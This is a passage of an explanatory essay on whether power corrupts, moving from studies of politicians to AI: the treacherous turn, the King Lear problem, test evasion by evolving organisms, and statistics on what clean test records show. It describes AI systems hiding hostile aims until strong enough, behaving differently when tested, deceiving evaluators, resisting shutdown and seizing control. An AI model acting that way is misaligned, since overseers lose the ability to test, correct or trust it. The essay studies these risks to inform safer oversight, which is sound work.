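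The same two people drew up the list and made the diagnoses, and they knew whom they were judging. Owen had also spent years in Parliament as a political opponent of Thatcher. In a fairer test, independent raters would read descriptions of each leader's behaviour before and after taking office, with names and dates removed. The test would also need a comparison group, such as leaders of the opposition who never became prime minister.

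Selection and opportunity could produce the same pattern. Parties tend to choose confident people as leaders. A backbencher who feels certain that history is on his side can do little more than argue his case publicly, but a prime minister who feels the same can start a war, and biographers will write about his certainty for decades.

Length of service causes another problem. Suppose that in any year of a leader's term there is a 3% chance of an incident that a biographer would take as a sign of a given symptom, and that this chance never rises. Over t years, the chance of recording that symptom at least once is

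1 − 0.97^t

which is about 6% after two years and 26% after ten. With 14 independent symptoms, a two-year leader has a 5% chance of collecting three or more, and a ten-year leader has a 75% chance. (The rule about unique symptoms would lower both figures.) The long-serving leader would appear to have developed a disorder in office without having changed at all. Thatcher and Blair each served for more than ten years.

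Case histories chosen and scored in this way cannot distinguish a leader who changed from one who finally had the chance to act on an old conviction. Owen and Davidson's idea is still plausible, and better evidence is hard to get because few researchers can survey a prime minister every year.

### Which explanation each study supports

The evidence from real officials is strongest for the explanation that office gives people new opportunities. Selection clearly exists, but it can favour either honest or dishonest people. Fewer studies support a change in disposition, and the best of them found that office strengthens a habit that has both good and bad uses.

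| Study | Explanation it best supports | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Wang, India | Selection of less honest people | Students' preferences, not actual appointments |
| Barfort and colleagues, Denmark | Selection of more honest people | The same |
| Enemark and colleagues, Zambia | Change in disposition, towards repaying favours | Losing may have changed the losers |
| Drazen and Ozbay, laboratory | Change in disposition, towards the voter who chose the leader | One voter per leader |
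| Chaudhuri and colleagues, India | Change in disposition, among women | Compares different people |
| Eggers and Hainmueller, Britain | New opportunity | Conservatives may have cared more about money |
| Fisman and colleagues, India | New opportunity | Self-declared assets of those who stood again |
| Ferraz and Finan, Brazil | New opportunity, when voters can no longer punish | Second-term mayors have also had power for longer |
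| Notsu and colleagues, Japan | New opportunity, when nobody runs against the mayor | Unopposed mayors may differ from others |
| Banerjee and colleagues, India | New opportunity, in the form of secrecy | Cannot explain why politicians and villagers differ |
| Owen and Davidson, heads of government | None reliably, though they argue for change in disposition | No blind rating and no comparison group |

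## The dispute since 2008 over whether power would corrupt an AI

Several studies of students and officials suggest that power changes what people want or notice, but they don't establish why. If the cause is human biology, a machine may not share it. In a 2008 blog post, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the cause is biological and that a well-designed AI would therefore be immune. Readers began disputing this in the comments. No capable language models existed then to test the claim, and the dispute has changed now that developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing.

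### Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument

Yudkowsky had set out the biological part of the argument a day earlier. A prehistoric man who used power over his group to take several wives and give his children more of the meat would have left more descendants. But nobody would have made him chief if he had announced this plan, and hiding it was risky because people are imperfect liars. A man who honestly believed that the old chief was corrupt and that he himself would rule better had nothing to hide. He would have left the most descendants if he then enjoyed power and began to take more than his share.

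Some invented numbers show why sincerity is an advantage. Suppose that ordinary men have 3 children on average, a fair chief has 4 and a chief who exploits his position has 8. A sincere candidate has a 30% chance of becoming chief, and a liar has a 10% chance.

| Type of man | Average number of children |
|---|---|
| Sincere, and stays fair as chief | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.3 |
| Plans to exploit power and lies about it | 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5 |
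| Sincere, then exploits power once he has it | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5 |

If sons inherit these tendencies, the last type will spread. Men of this type don't plan to abuse power, and their good intentions are real until they become chief. On this account, corruptibility is an inherited trait that stays hidden until a person gains power, so a clean record and a sincere promise don't show that someone lacks it. Yudkowsky thought nearly everyone has it, and warned readers not to think of corrupt rulers as "evil mutants" unlike themselves.

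He also described feeling this temptation himself. After a reporter wrote a hostile article about him, he began writing his own account and realised that he could make the reporter look bad without anyone contradicting him. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure that took a few minutes to fade. His account is honest and quite persuasive as a description of temptation, but one man's feelings cannot show whether the temptation came from his genes or his upbringing.

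Yudkowsky argued that if people have this trait, they should distrust any impression that seizing power would be best for the group, because the trait would produce that impression whether or not it was true. He concluded that people need a flat rule against cheating to gain power, even for the good of the group, but that an AI without the trait would not. He wrote that such an AI becoming corrupted by power would be "like it starting to bleed red blood", because the tendency depends on particular brain circuits that our genes build, which would not appear in software by themselves.

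He made this claim only about a "Friendly AI", his term for an AI successfully designed to be good for humanity. Even without being corrupted, an AI with bad goals could seize power simply because power is useful.

By the same reasoning, a mind with a different origin may lack our decency as well as our corruptibility, if human kindness is also an accident of our ancestry. *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes hypothetical aliens with precise instincts about kinship. They might favour a relative who shares half their inheritance over one who shares an eighth, form other alliances only by explicit agreement, and never develop the loose fellow feeling that people can extend to anyone.

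### The objections of 2008

Yudkowsky himself raised a serious objection. Hunter-gatherer bands tend to be egalitarian, and the men in them stop anyone from rising far above the rest. If the band in the example drives out an exploitative chief, so that he has only 1 child, the average for the sincere man who turns exploitative falls from 4.5 to 2.4, well below that of the man who stays fair. The explanation therefore holds only if men who exploited power had more children over many generations, and Yudkowsky had no measurements showing that they did.

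Phil Goetz, one of the readers, asked Yudkowsky to define "corrupt" and to think hard about whether powerful people really are more corrupt than others. Nobody had tested the evolutionary story, but researchers can check at least one prediction from it, Yudkowsky's suspicion that the trait was stronger in men. In the dice-rolling study of village councillors in West Bengal, only the women seemed less honest if they had held office before. A single study cannot refute a theory about prehistory, but this one is some evidence against the version in which the trait is stronger in men.

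Even if power does corrupt, the cause need not be an inherited drive for power. Another reader pointed out that a bored animal will learn to play annoying games with its trainer, because creatures that learn by exploring tend to repeat whatever gets a striking response. Ordering people about often gets such a response, so a clerk might come to enjoy making people wait, as might a machine that learned by trial and error. The reader thought such clerks were better evidence than presidents and tyrants, who have sought power fanatically, but admitted that laziness or resentment of the rules could also explain how petty officials behave.

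Goetz then asked whether the causes of corruption were peculiar to human evolution or would also apply to AIs that compete with each other. A commenter called Kaj replied that animals need built-in tendencies because they cannot work out what would help them survive, whereas an AI could adopt a ruthless tactic when it was useful and drop it afterwards. Competition would therefore be unlikely to make an AI permanently ruthless. Goetz answered that this made no difference if corrupt behaviour was advantageous, because an AI could reason its way to that behaviour in a millisecond. Kaj agreed that this was possible.

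Kaj and Goetz both had a point, because they were discussing different explanations. Kaj gave a reason to doubt that an AI's disposition would change, while Goetz worried about the new opportunities power would give it. Replacing the offender would not solve the problem Goetz raised, because the replacement would face the same circumstances, as with the statesmen in Bright's remark.

Stuart Armstrong suggested that a person can become corrupt by carrying on exactly as before. A builder who does favours for his friends is being a good friend, but if he becomes a politician and keeps doing them, he is corrupt. Someone objected that the politician is giving away public resources, which is true, but what he wants need not have changed. Tacitus described Galba in this way. An AI assistant that has learned to take its user's side could have the same problem if a company let it choose between suppliers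 and one of them was the user.

### Decency among equals

One of Yudkowsky's readers offered an explanation with no evolution in it. Morality, on this view, is a way of settling conflicts between people of roughly equal power, and somebody with much more power than the rest has less need to settle. The condition for cheating to pay is

gain from cheating > chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation

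Suppose that you would gain 10 by cheating a neighbour, but there is a 50% chance that the neighbour would retaliate and you would lose 30. Your expected loss is 15, which is more than the gain, so you don't cheat. If you become so powerful that retaliation would take only 12 from you, your expected loss falls to 6 and you come out ahead by cheating. The same arithmetic applies to any agent that weighs losses against gains, whether it is a person or an AI.

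Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, a page of notes on human counterparts to AI safety problems, quotes a commenter who applied this idea to AI. The commenter argued that people are friendly largely as a means of cooperating with others of similar power, and that this friendliness often breaks down when someone gains a lot more power. An AI that faithfully imitated typical human friendliness would therefore turn unfriendly as its power grew, even if nobody tampered with it and it did not modify itself.

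This is a good argument if the premise is true, but the evidence for the premise is mixed. In the Indian experiment that let people pass off selfish choices as chance, most politicians and villagers gave a stranger nothing. But in the Swiss money games, some of the most powerful leaders took nothing from followers who could not retaliate. Some people do seem to stay decent when they have more power than others, and an AI that learned from human behaviour would have examples of both kinds.

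In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, the computer engineer Wei Dai explains differently why power might corrupt people, without assuming that their decency is a bargain. Machine learning systems often fail under distribution shift, when they meet situations unlike those they were trained on, and Dai sees no reason why human values should be different. People formed their values in a narrow range of situations. If AI gave them a great deal of power very quickly, their moral development might not keep up, and their values might stop applying or give more or less random answers. For instance, most of us have firm views about whether to read a friend's diary, but no practice in deciding whether to let everyone erase painful memories.

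If power corrupts in the usual sense of Acton's maxim, rulers should become more selfish. If their values instead stop guiding them, as in Dai's account, some should become selfish and others reckless, fanatical or absurdly generous. Students in the money games shifted towards selfishness, but they controlled only a few dollars, and Dai is concerned with much larger changes.

When Dai discussed this with AI researchers, one objected that people can reason explicitly and should be able to notice when a situation is too strange for their intuitions. Dai agreed that this helps, but pointed out that reasoning and intuition can both be wrong in the same direction, as when people talk themselves into what they already want. Rulers are likely to do this because they have a lot to gain from certain conclusions.

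Dai has since considered a bleaker view, close to the one that Issawiki quotes, in which altruism is a pretence that people evolved to keep up until they had enough power to drop it. The example was Mao Zedong, who seemed sincerely idealistic when young. Yudkowsky's story could explain Mao equally well, and so could selection, since a revolution tends to promote its most ruthless members. Mao's case alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

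Dai's account has two implications for AI. First, a perfectly obedient and incorruptible AI delegate could still take orders from a person who is neither. Dai adds that an AI might make matters worse by supplying that person, on request, with moral arguments that are persuasive but wrong. Second, an AI that learned its values from people would have learned them from the same narrow range of situations. If human values give no sensible answer about some new kind of power, the AI could not have learned one from them.

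### When selection would make an AI selfish

Yudkowsky assumed that an AI would have no evolutionary history of its own, but the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will acquire one. Biologists often say that natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, some leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble their parents. AI systems vary, companies keep and copy the successful ones, and new versions resemble old ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expected it to produce selfish AIs.

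In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders don't let dogs that bite people have puppies. In the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed, those that grab resources for themselves tend to leave more offspring. Developers currently decide which AI systems to copy, release or delete, so AI is domesticated in the sense that people control its reproduction. It isn't necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs, and an army might select AI systems for being lethal.

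Boudry and Friederich do not think that commercial competition changes this by itself, because customers and engineers still choose what they want. They worry more about AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision as computer viruses do. If the copies varied, those best at obtaining money and computing time and at avoiding deletion would become more common. AI would then have the kind of ancestry that Yudkowsky said it lacked. However, an intelligent system might plan its successors, in which case the selection would not be blind.

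A weakness of the comparison with dogs is that a breeder can only select against biting that somebody notices. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that understands what its developers are selecting for and hides its selfishness. They reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so hiding cannot explain how it became selfish. This works against Hendrycks, who was trying to explain how AI would become selfish. It is less reassuring about AI in general, because a model might pick up selfish tendencies in some other way, and selection by test results would then favour the models that hid them best. Boudry and Friederich also deliberately leave aside the argument that power is useful for almost any goal, which does not depend on natural selection.

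### Human mechanisms and their counterparts in language models

The ways in which power is thought to change people have very different requirements, whatever their evolutionary origin. Some require a body, while others would affect almost anything that makes decisions based on what it is told.

Hormones are the clearest example of something a language model lacks. In the Swiss money games, added power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone. Connecting a model to a payment account doesn't change its weights. Models receive rewards in training but ordinarily not after deployment, so they have no obvious counterpart to the rush of pleasure that Yudkowsky felt.

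Training could still leave a model with a tendency to seek control. An agent that practises on thousands of software tasks, and scores higher whenever it first gives itself administrator rights, will learn to take those rights and may keep taking them in jobs that do not need them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, mentions an acquired drive towards power or survival as one possible reading of experiments in which models deceived people or resisted shutdown. This resembles the 2008 objection about bored animals. But the model would have acquired the tendency before anyone gave it a position of authority, so the position would only reveal it.

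Powerful people also depend less on others. Guinote's theory suggests that they may pay attention to subordinates only while they need something from them. A model does not feel more secure after a promotion and never needed anybody's company, but during training its answers had to earn good ratings from people or programs. It may have learned to treat people well in general, or only when their approval counts. Both would have earned the same ratings, but they would lead to different behavior in a job where nobody's approval counts any more.

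Flattery and filtered information could mislead an AI in much the same way as they mislead a person in power. A minister hears good news from subordinates who want promotion, and after a few years may sincerely believe that a failing policy is working. This effect doesn't depend on hormones, so an AI could be subject to it too. If an AI delegate controls a budget, contractors, employees and other AI agents all have a reason to tell it whatever will get them money. The model knows little about its situation beyond what it reads in its input, so its decisions could get steadily worse even though its weights are the same ones that passed the tests. It may be more vulnerable to this than the minister, who can go and look at a new bridge in person. However, the operator can keep a copy of everything the model read and check it against other sources, which nobody can do with a minister's conversations.

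Accountability is harder to compare. Brazilian mayors stole less when they could run for re-election, but a model has no salary to lose and cannot go to prison. Its developer can retrain or replace it, and whether that prospect affects its behaviour is an empirical question. Weaker supervision could also affect a model without any fear of punishment, if it learned in training to behave carefully when there were signs of being checked. Some models can already distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two. For a model that had learned this, a job with little supervision would have some of the same effect that a final term has on a mayor.

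Habits formed in office depend on what carries over from one day to the next. Between updates, a model without memory starts each task from the same weights, so it cannot gradually become corrupt through habit. However, developers often add memory because users find a forgetful assistant annoying. If an agent approves an expense claim without a receipt and nobody complains, it might save a note that receipts are optional, then read the note the next day and treat it as policy. The note would not fade, as a human official's memory of a lapse might.

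Further training could make such habits permanent. If a developer trains the next version on records of the agent's work and counts every unchallenged approval as a success, the habit becomes part of the weights and every copy of the new version has it. But the developer can delete the notes or go back to the old weights, a remedy that no electorate has.

The last mechanism is imitation, which Yudkowsky's argument allowed for least. Models learn from text that includes histories of emperors, novels about tyrants, stories in which computers seize control, and probably Acton's letter. If an operator tells a model to act as a dictator's chief of staff, it may do what such a person does in those texts. People imitate what they have read or watched too. The Stanford guard, for example, said he was copying a prison film.

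Imitation could also make a model behave better in office, since the books include honest judges and George Washington. But newspapers rarely report that an official has behaved honestly, so written accounts of power probably overrepresent abuse. Acton's list of wicked rulers had the same bias. A model might therefore learn an exaggerated version of the maxim and act on it. Researchers have begun to measure how much a high-status role changes what models do.

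### What changes when an AI learns from human writing

Two premises of the 2008 argument have held up well. Language models have no ancestors who seized power and exploited it, and complicated traits do not appear in software for no reason. But these premises no longer imply that a model must lack the tendency to be corrupted by power, because a model can copy behaviour without sharing the history that produced it.

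One commenter anticipated something like this, writing that programmers were unlikely to give an AI our bias towards power on purpose but might put in something vaguely analogous by accident. Training on human writing makes such an accident much easier. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that he was describing a carefully designed AI that makes well-calibrated estimates, and that language models are very different. His conclusion may be right about the AI he described, but companies are giving authority to language models.

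Human writing may also give an AI some of the decency that a mind of non-human origin could lack, as *Human Values Are Contingent* warns. Carlsmith points out that models have to understand ideas such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, which makes these ideas more likely to shape their later aims. This is not guaranteed, since a con man can understand honesty without being honest. But a model that has absorbed human ideas about how to treat people is more likely than Yudkowsky's designed machine to have both human virtues and human vices.

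This weakens Yudkowsky's exemption for AI. He wanted people to obey flat prohibitions because their judgement about power is biased, but he said he would not be alarmed if a Friendly AI decided to sacrifice one person to save five. A model that may have copied the bias needs the prohibition for the same reason people do. Carlsmith also wants AI systems to have something like prohibitions, though mainly for another reason. He thinks a powerful AI pursuing a slightly wrong long-term goal as hard as it can would be disastrous, and that developers should therefore aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, whatever the outcome.

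Carlsmith argues that such refusals need not rest on fully human motives. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different idea that produced the same behaviour throughout training. In his view, the difference is dangerous only if schmonesty departs from honesty in situations that the AI will actually meet. Two honest people also disagree about strange cases, and we trust both of them in ordinary ones. Carlsmith compares the task to recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph, which image classifiers do fairly well, although they make some mistakes that no person would. This is a lower standard than producing the most catlike image possible, where a small flaw in the idea of a cat could spoil the result.

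Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the essay, nonetheless calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives to keep AIs smarter than us from taking control. He also expects any workable prohibition to have a finite weight, since an AI that treated the smallest risk of telling a lie as infinitely bad would be useless. A large enough gain could then outweigh the prohibition, as may have happened with some leaders in the Swiss money games.

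The comparison with schmonesty is less comforting when applied to decency. Suppose one model has learned to be decent to people and another to be decent only to people who can retaliate. Most human writing about everyday life fits both, because most people deal mainly with others who can retaliate. An odd idea of honesty might go wrong only in some rare case that never comes up, but these two ideas of decency imply different behaviour as soon as the model has power over someone weak. Good behaviour in a wide variety of ordinary situations is therefore much less reassuring about this flaw than about most others.

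## Why tests without power may not predict conduct with power

A model that had learned to be decent only to people who could retaliate would behave well in most tests and badly once it held power, even though it hadn't changed. Several writers on AI risk have built arguments on this possibility. Their arguments mostly rely on the new opportunities that power gives an AI rather than on any change in its motives, so they apply even to an AI that power could never corrupt in Pitt's sense.

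### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a few decades in which AI systems take over driving trains, cars and military vehicles. They sometimes cause accidents through poor judgement, but smarter systems cause fewer, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a much more general AI and test it in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from doing harm. It cooperates, and does so better as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out. Once it is strong enough, it turns on them "without warning or provocation" and pursues its own goals. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn.

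In a passage quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's *Treacherous turns in the wild* (2021), Nick Bostrom argues that an unfriendly AI will behave as well in the sandbox as a friendly one if it is clever enough to see that good behaviour will get it released. The unfriendly AI need not hate anyone. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* explains that once such an AI is strong enough, it can get more by force than by cooperation, much as someone with little to fear from retaliation can gain by cheating a neighbour.

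How much a clean test record should reassure us depends on how well an unfriendly AI can hide. Suppose, for illustration, that a new AI has a 10% chance of being unfriendly and passes 10,000 tests. If an unfriendly AI would always pass, the chance that this one is unfriendly is still 10%, and more tests would not lower it. But if an unfriendly AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving itself away in each test, it would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing them all. The clean record would then lower the chance that this AI is unfriendly from 10% to about 1 in 200,000.

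Something like a treacherous turn has happened without any intelligence. Muehlhauser recounts that about 25 years ago, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was working with simulated organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The rates held steady for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had used the same inputs in every test, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever they received those inputs.

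Ofria then made the test inputs random, like those in the ordinary environment. The organisms evolved to sometimes perform and sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so one that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the ordinary environment and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

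These organisms could not plan, but deleting the ones that failed the test still favoured those that behaved differently during it. This is the weakness in the comparison between AI developers and dog breeders. Ofria solved the problem by watching what the organisms did outside the test, which worked only because he could still delete them there.

### The King Lear problem

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares the developers of advanced AI to King Lear. Before giving up his throne, Shakespeare's Lear asks his three daughters how much they love him, to decide what share of the kingdom each will get. Two flatter him, then show their contempt as soon as they rule and he does not. The third, Cordelia, refuses to flatter him, and he disinherits her. His test therefore rewards the two bad candidates and eliminates the good one.

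Karnofsky's other example is Volkswagen. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this by testing cars on real roads and by working out how the cheating device operated. He doubts either method would work for a very powerful AI, since nobody should give an AI a real chance to overpower humanity just to see what it does, and developers often cannot tell what is happening inside a model.

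Karnofsky uses the name "King Lear problem" for two different cases. In one, the AI is calculating, like Lear's daughters. It has a goal its developers would not approve of, and behaves well for as long as they can retrain it or shut it down. In the other, the AI's good behaviour is sincere, but it has never had the options that power brings.

In a September 2025 talk, Carlsmith gave examples of how a sincere AI could go wrong. One might never steal because it objects to breaking locks, and then turn out not to object to breaking electronic ones. Another might behave well because it believes something like a religion in which God punishes wrongdoers, and stop behaving well once it learns enough to give up that belief. The first AI wants the same things throughout, but its developers had misunderstood what it objected to, and no test had given it an electronic lock.

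One of Bostrom's examples falls between the two cases. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first, it can do this only by being helpful and pleasant and by earning money, so it does these things and hides nothing. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is not yet strong enough to do this against people's wishes, it may start to hide its plan, even though its goal has not changed.

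What testers can learn depends on whether an AI is sincere or calculating. A sincere AI will try to answer truthfully when they ask how it would use more authority, although it may be as wrong about itself as Pitt thought the members of the Commons were. More varied tests should uncover many of its odd gaps. A calculating AI will try to mislead the testers, and even its failures may be deceptive. Bostrom suggests that an AI that expected its replacement to share its goals might malfunction in a reassuring way, so that engineers would believe they had learned something and trust the next system more.

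Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it generally prefers to give its model good values and judgement instead of strict rules, partly so that the model can act well in situations the rules don't anticipate. This could help with the AI that objected only to breaking locks, because the kind of lock would not matter to an AI that understood why stealing is wrong. It would help less with an AI that only pretends to share the values. Judgement is also harder to test than obedience to a rule, since the testers have to decide what good judgement would have been.

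### From safe situations to dangerous ones

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith calls the general problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He divides the inputs an AI might face into safe and dangerous ones, counting the options open to the AI as part of the input along with the text it reads. An input is dangerous if it gives the AI an option with a real chance of taking control from humanity, so that people are relying on the AI to turn it down. Developers can train and test an AI on safe inputs as often as they like, but testing it on dangerous ones risks the takeover they want to prevent, and if the AI fails, they may never get to try again.

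So at some point the AI has to go from safe inputs to dangerous ones and behave well the first time. Each more capable AI that follows has to make a leap of its own. Carlsmith does not think this is hopeless, since the first human landing on the moon succeeded after many tests of other kinds. Five things make it harder with AI:

- People may be unable to judge an AI's behaviour even when it is safe to watch, for instance because its work is too complicated. If they reward lies they cannot detect, they may train it to lie.
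- They may recognise bad behaviour and still be unable to get rid of it. Developers have not managed to stop users from tricking models into breaking their rules.
- Some safe tests are out of reach, such as thousands of repetitions of a job that takes months. Fewer tests are safe as AI improves, because a sufficiently persuasive AI might be dangerous even to talk to.
- The AI may be working against the tests. Reactor engineers have a hard job, but the reactor is not trying to fool them.
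- Nobody understands a model's internal reasoning well enough to check whether it would behave well in a new situation.

Carlsmith thinks the fourth difficulty is probably the worst. It is related to the first, since an AI that wants to deceive people can do so most easily where they cannot judge its work. But he adds that a fault in training need not lead to disaster. For example, an AI that has learned to cheat on programming tests will not necessarily try to take over the world when it gets the chance.

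Most AI delegates will never face an input that is dangerous in Carlsmith's sense. An agent that pays a company's bills could steal a great deal, but the police and courts would still function afterwards, and other companies could learn from the loss. If such an agent behaved well in tests but stole once it controlled real money, the harm would be limited to the company.

### Why people trust a friend who has never had the chance

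Carlsmith gives a reason not to overstate this problem. He is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him if he gave Bob a gun, even though Bob has never been in a position to shoot him. If people can reasonably trust Bob without testing him this way, perhaps they can trust an AI without a similar test.

When Carlsmith returned to Bob in the talk, he mentioned several things that support this trust: Bob's behaviour so far, Bob's desire to stay out of prison, and what people know about human beings in general, helped a little by knowing what it is like to be one.

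Bob's record is also better evidence than it looks. He has presumably sat at dinner with his friends many times with a sharp knife in his hand, so he could already have attacked them, and a gun would only make that easier. Many other people have also held guns near their friends, so we already know how people tend to behave in that situation.

An AI can have a far longer record than Bob's, because researchers can rerun the same weights as often as they like. Carlsmith thinks people may fairly soon have better grounds to trust an AI of roughly human ability to refuse an option to take over the world than to trust a human with that option. This standard is lower than it sounds, because he would not be comfortable giving the option to a human either.

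The other two supports are weaker for an AI. Nobody has watched thousands of AIs turn down a real chance to take control, as people have watched one another with guns. On a dangerous input, the AI would also have little reason to fear punishment, because it might be able to overpower anyone who tried to punish it. The right comparison is Bob with an army and no courts to punish him. What people know about how humans behave in that position is much less reassuring than what they know about friends with guns.

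### What 10,000 clean tests can establish

Suppose that a company tests an AI delegate on 10,000 decisions about whether to pay an invoice, and it makes no improper payments. If the true chance of an improper payment is p, and the tests are independent of each other, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)^10,000

If a system's true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, it would have about a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller, so after 10,000 clean tests statisticians put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives this limit approximately.

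If the agent made improper payments at the upper limit of 3 in 10,000, it would make 300 of them over a million similar decisions. The true rate may be far lower, perhaps zero, but the tests cannot establish that. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need three million tests without an improper payment.

The tests may also be less independent than they look. If the company wrote 100 invoices and made 100 slightly different versions of each, and the agent always treats the versions alike, the company has effectively run 100 tests rather than 10,000. The upper limit on the rate of improper payments is then about 3%, or 30,000 in a million.

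More testing fixes both of these problems, but it does not help with decisions of a kind that the tests left out. Let s be the share of such decisions in the job and q the agent's failure rate on them. Then

failure rate on the job = (1 − s) × p + s × q

The 10,000 tests limit p, the rate of misconduct in situations like those tested, but q, the rate in situations the tests left out, could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose one decision in 1,000 gives the agent a chance to move money undetected, and the tests never included such a chance. If the agent takes the money every time, the company could suffer 1,000 improper payments in a million decisions, on top of the 300 that the limit on p allows. In a treacherous turn, an agent behaves well until it has enough power to get away with behaving badly. The share of decisions made in untested situations, s, is then tiny and q is 1, but a single decision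 may be enough to cause serious harm.

### Extending authority in steps

The obvious answer is to increase power in small steps. An employer lets a new bookkeeper handle small sums at first, then larger ones as the bookkeeper proves reliable. A company could do the same with its AI delegate.

| Authority | What good conduct shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about invoices | The agent knows the rules | Whether it follows them when it can act |
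| Prepares payments for a clerk to approve | It proposes proper payments when someone checks them all | Whether it needs the checks |
| Pays small bills, and auditors check a sample | It behaves well when they might not catch it | Whether larger sums would tempt it |
| Pays all bills, and auditors can reverse any payment | It behaves well with large sums | Whether it would do so if nobody could correct it |
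| Also controls the audits and its own permissions | Too late to matter if the answer is bad | |

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, defends this approach in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before AI is able to kill everyone from the time after, and regard the move from one to the other as the central difficulty. Barak thinks this is too binary. AI has improved continuously so far, and he expects people to see and learn from many smaller accidents long before any AI could cause a catastrophe.

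In an online supplement to their book, quoted by a reader in the discussion of Barak's post, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that someone is thinking of making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country. They consider first making him mock dictator of a town. This would be a poor test, because the townspeople would be watching and could still beat him up. A real dictator could order an army to intimidate parliament, which is very different from abusing a pretend office.

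A reply in the same discussion describes a more realistic career for this Bob. He starts as an intern, becomes a junior and then a senior employee, manages a team of other Bobs and eventually becomes mayor of a real town. To surprise everyone as dictator, he would have to hide his intentions perfectly at every stage, while still making mistakes at everything else. The argument is good, and the earlier calculation supports it, since an AI that slipped once in 1,000 tests would almost certainly have given itself away. It also counts against Bostrom's story, in which nobody recognises any warning sign.

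But a gradual increase in authority does not guarantee a gradual change in behaviour. Suppose an agent values a successful theft at 100 and loses 50 if it fails, because its developer retrains it. If p is its chance of success, it will steal when

100 × p > 50 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above one third. If the agent's chances at the five levels of authority in the table are 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, it will behave perfectly at the first four and steal at the fifth. Its wants are the same at every level, and a graph of its conduct would be flat until the end.

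Early warning is more likely if there are many different agents. Some will value success more or fear failure less, and one that is willing to steal at a 5% chance of success will expose the rest. One commenter pointed out that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway because it expects a more powerful AI to replace it, and that its failure would be a useful warning. Another asked what would happen if each generation of scheming AIs were equally happy for a later one to take over, since they could then all wait. Barak's side considered it unlikely that a model would both care only about takeover and identify so closely with its successors.

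Researchers may also catch only the schemers that are bad at hiding. Suppose that AIs above a capability level of 40 can reliably hide their aims, and that takeover becomes possible at 80. Researchers could then study only the schemers below 40, and would have to hope that whatever worked on those kept working up to 80. If developers were racing each other, they might not have long to study even the schemers they could catch.

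Carlsmith suggests getting more out of the steps by practising the transition itself. He imagines an AI that has never dealt with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Throughout its training, it could press a button to get more computing power, which would help with almost any task, but its developers trained it not to. To find out whether it will press the button when it first meets a Dolphins fan, they can also keep fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of its training, then introduce them one group at a time. If the AI leaves the button alone each time, and is not trying to mislead anyone, it will very probably leave it alone with Dolphins fans too.

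The deliberately silly example shows that an unfamiliar situation is not always risky. A commenter on Barak's post made the same point by noting that machines built in America usually work in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares have to explain why the move from weak to powerful AI is different, and they have a fairly good explanation for the last step. The differences between Jets fans and Dolphins fans don't affect the value of the button. But the last step changes whether anyone can catch, stop and correct the AI, and that possibility is what kept a calculating AI honest.

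For a sincere AI, the last step differs less from the earlier ones. Its good behaviour with larger and larger sums and less and less supervision is real evidence that it will continue to behave well, although some new option may still expose a gap like the one with electronic locks. In the essay on human-like motives, Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often count bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that the problem is hard, but do not count good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. He is right that both should count, but how much they count for the last step depends on how likely it is that the AI has been calculating all along, which may not be clear from the earlier steps.

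Carlsmith also advises developers not to increase an AI's abilities and its authority at the same time. They should make it more capable while it has no dangerous options, study it thoroughly, and only then give it more authority. He compares this to predicting whether a very nice person would rob you, which is hard enough without first giving the person a drug that increases intelligence. Companies find this advice inconvenient because they often want to replace an old model with a new one on the day the new one is released.

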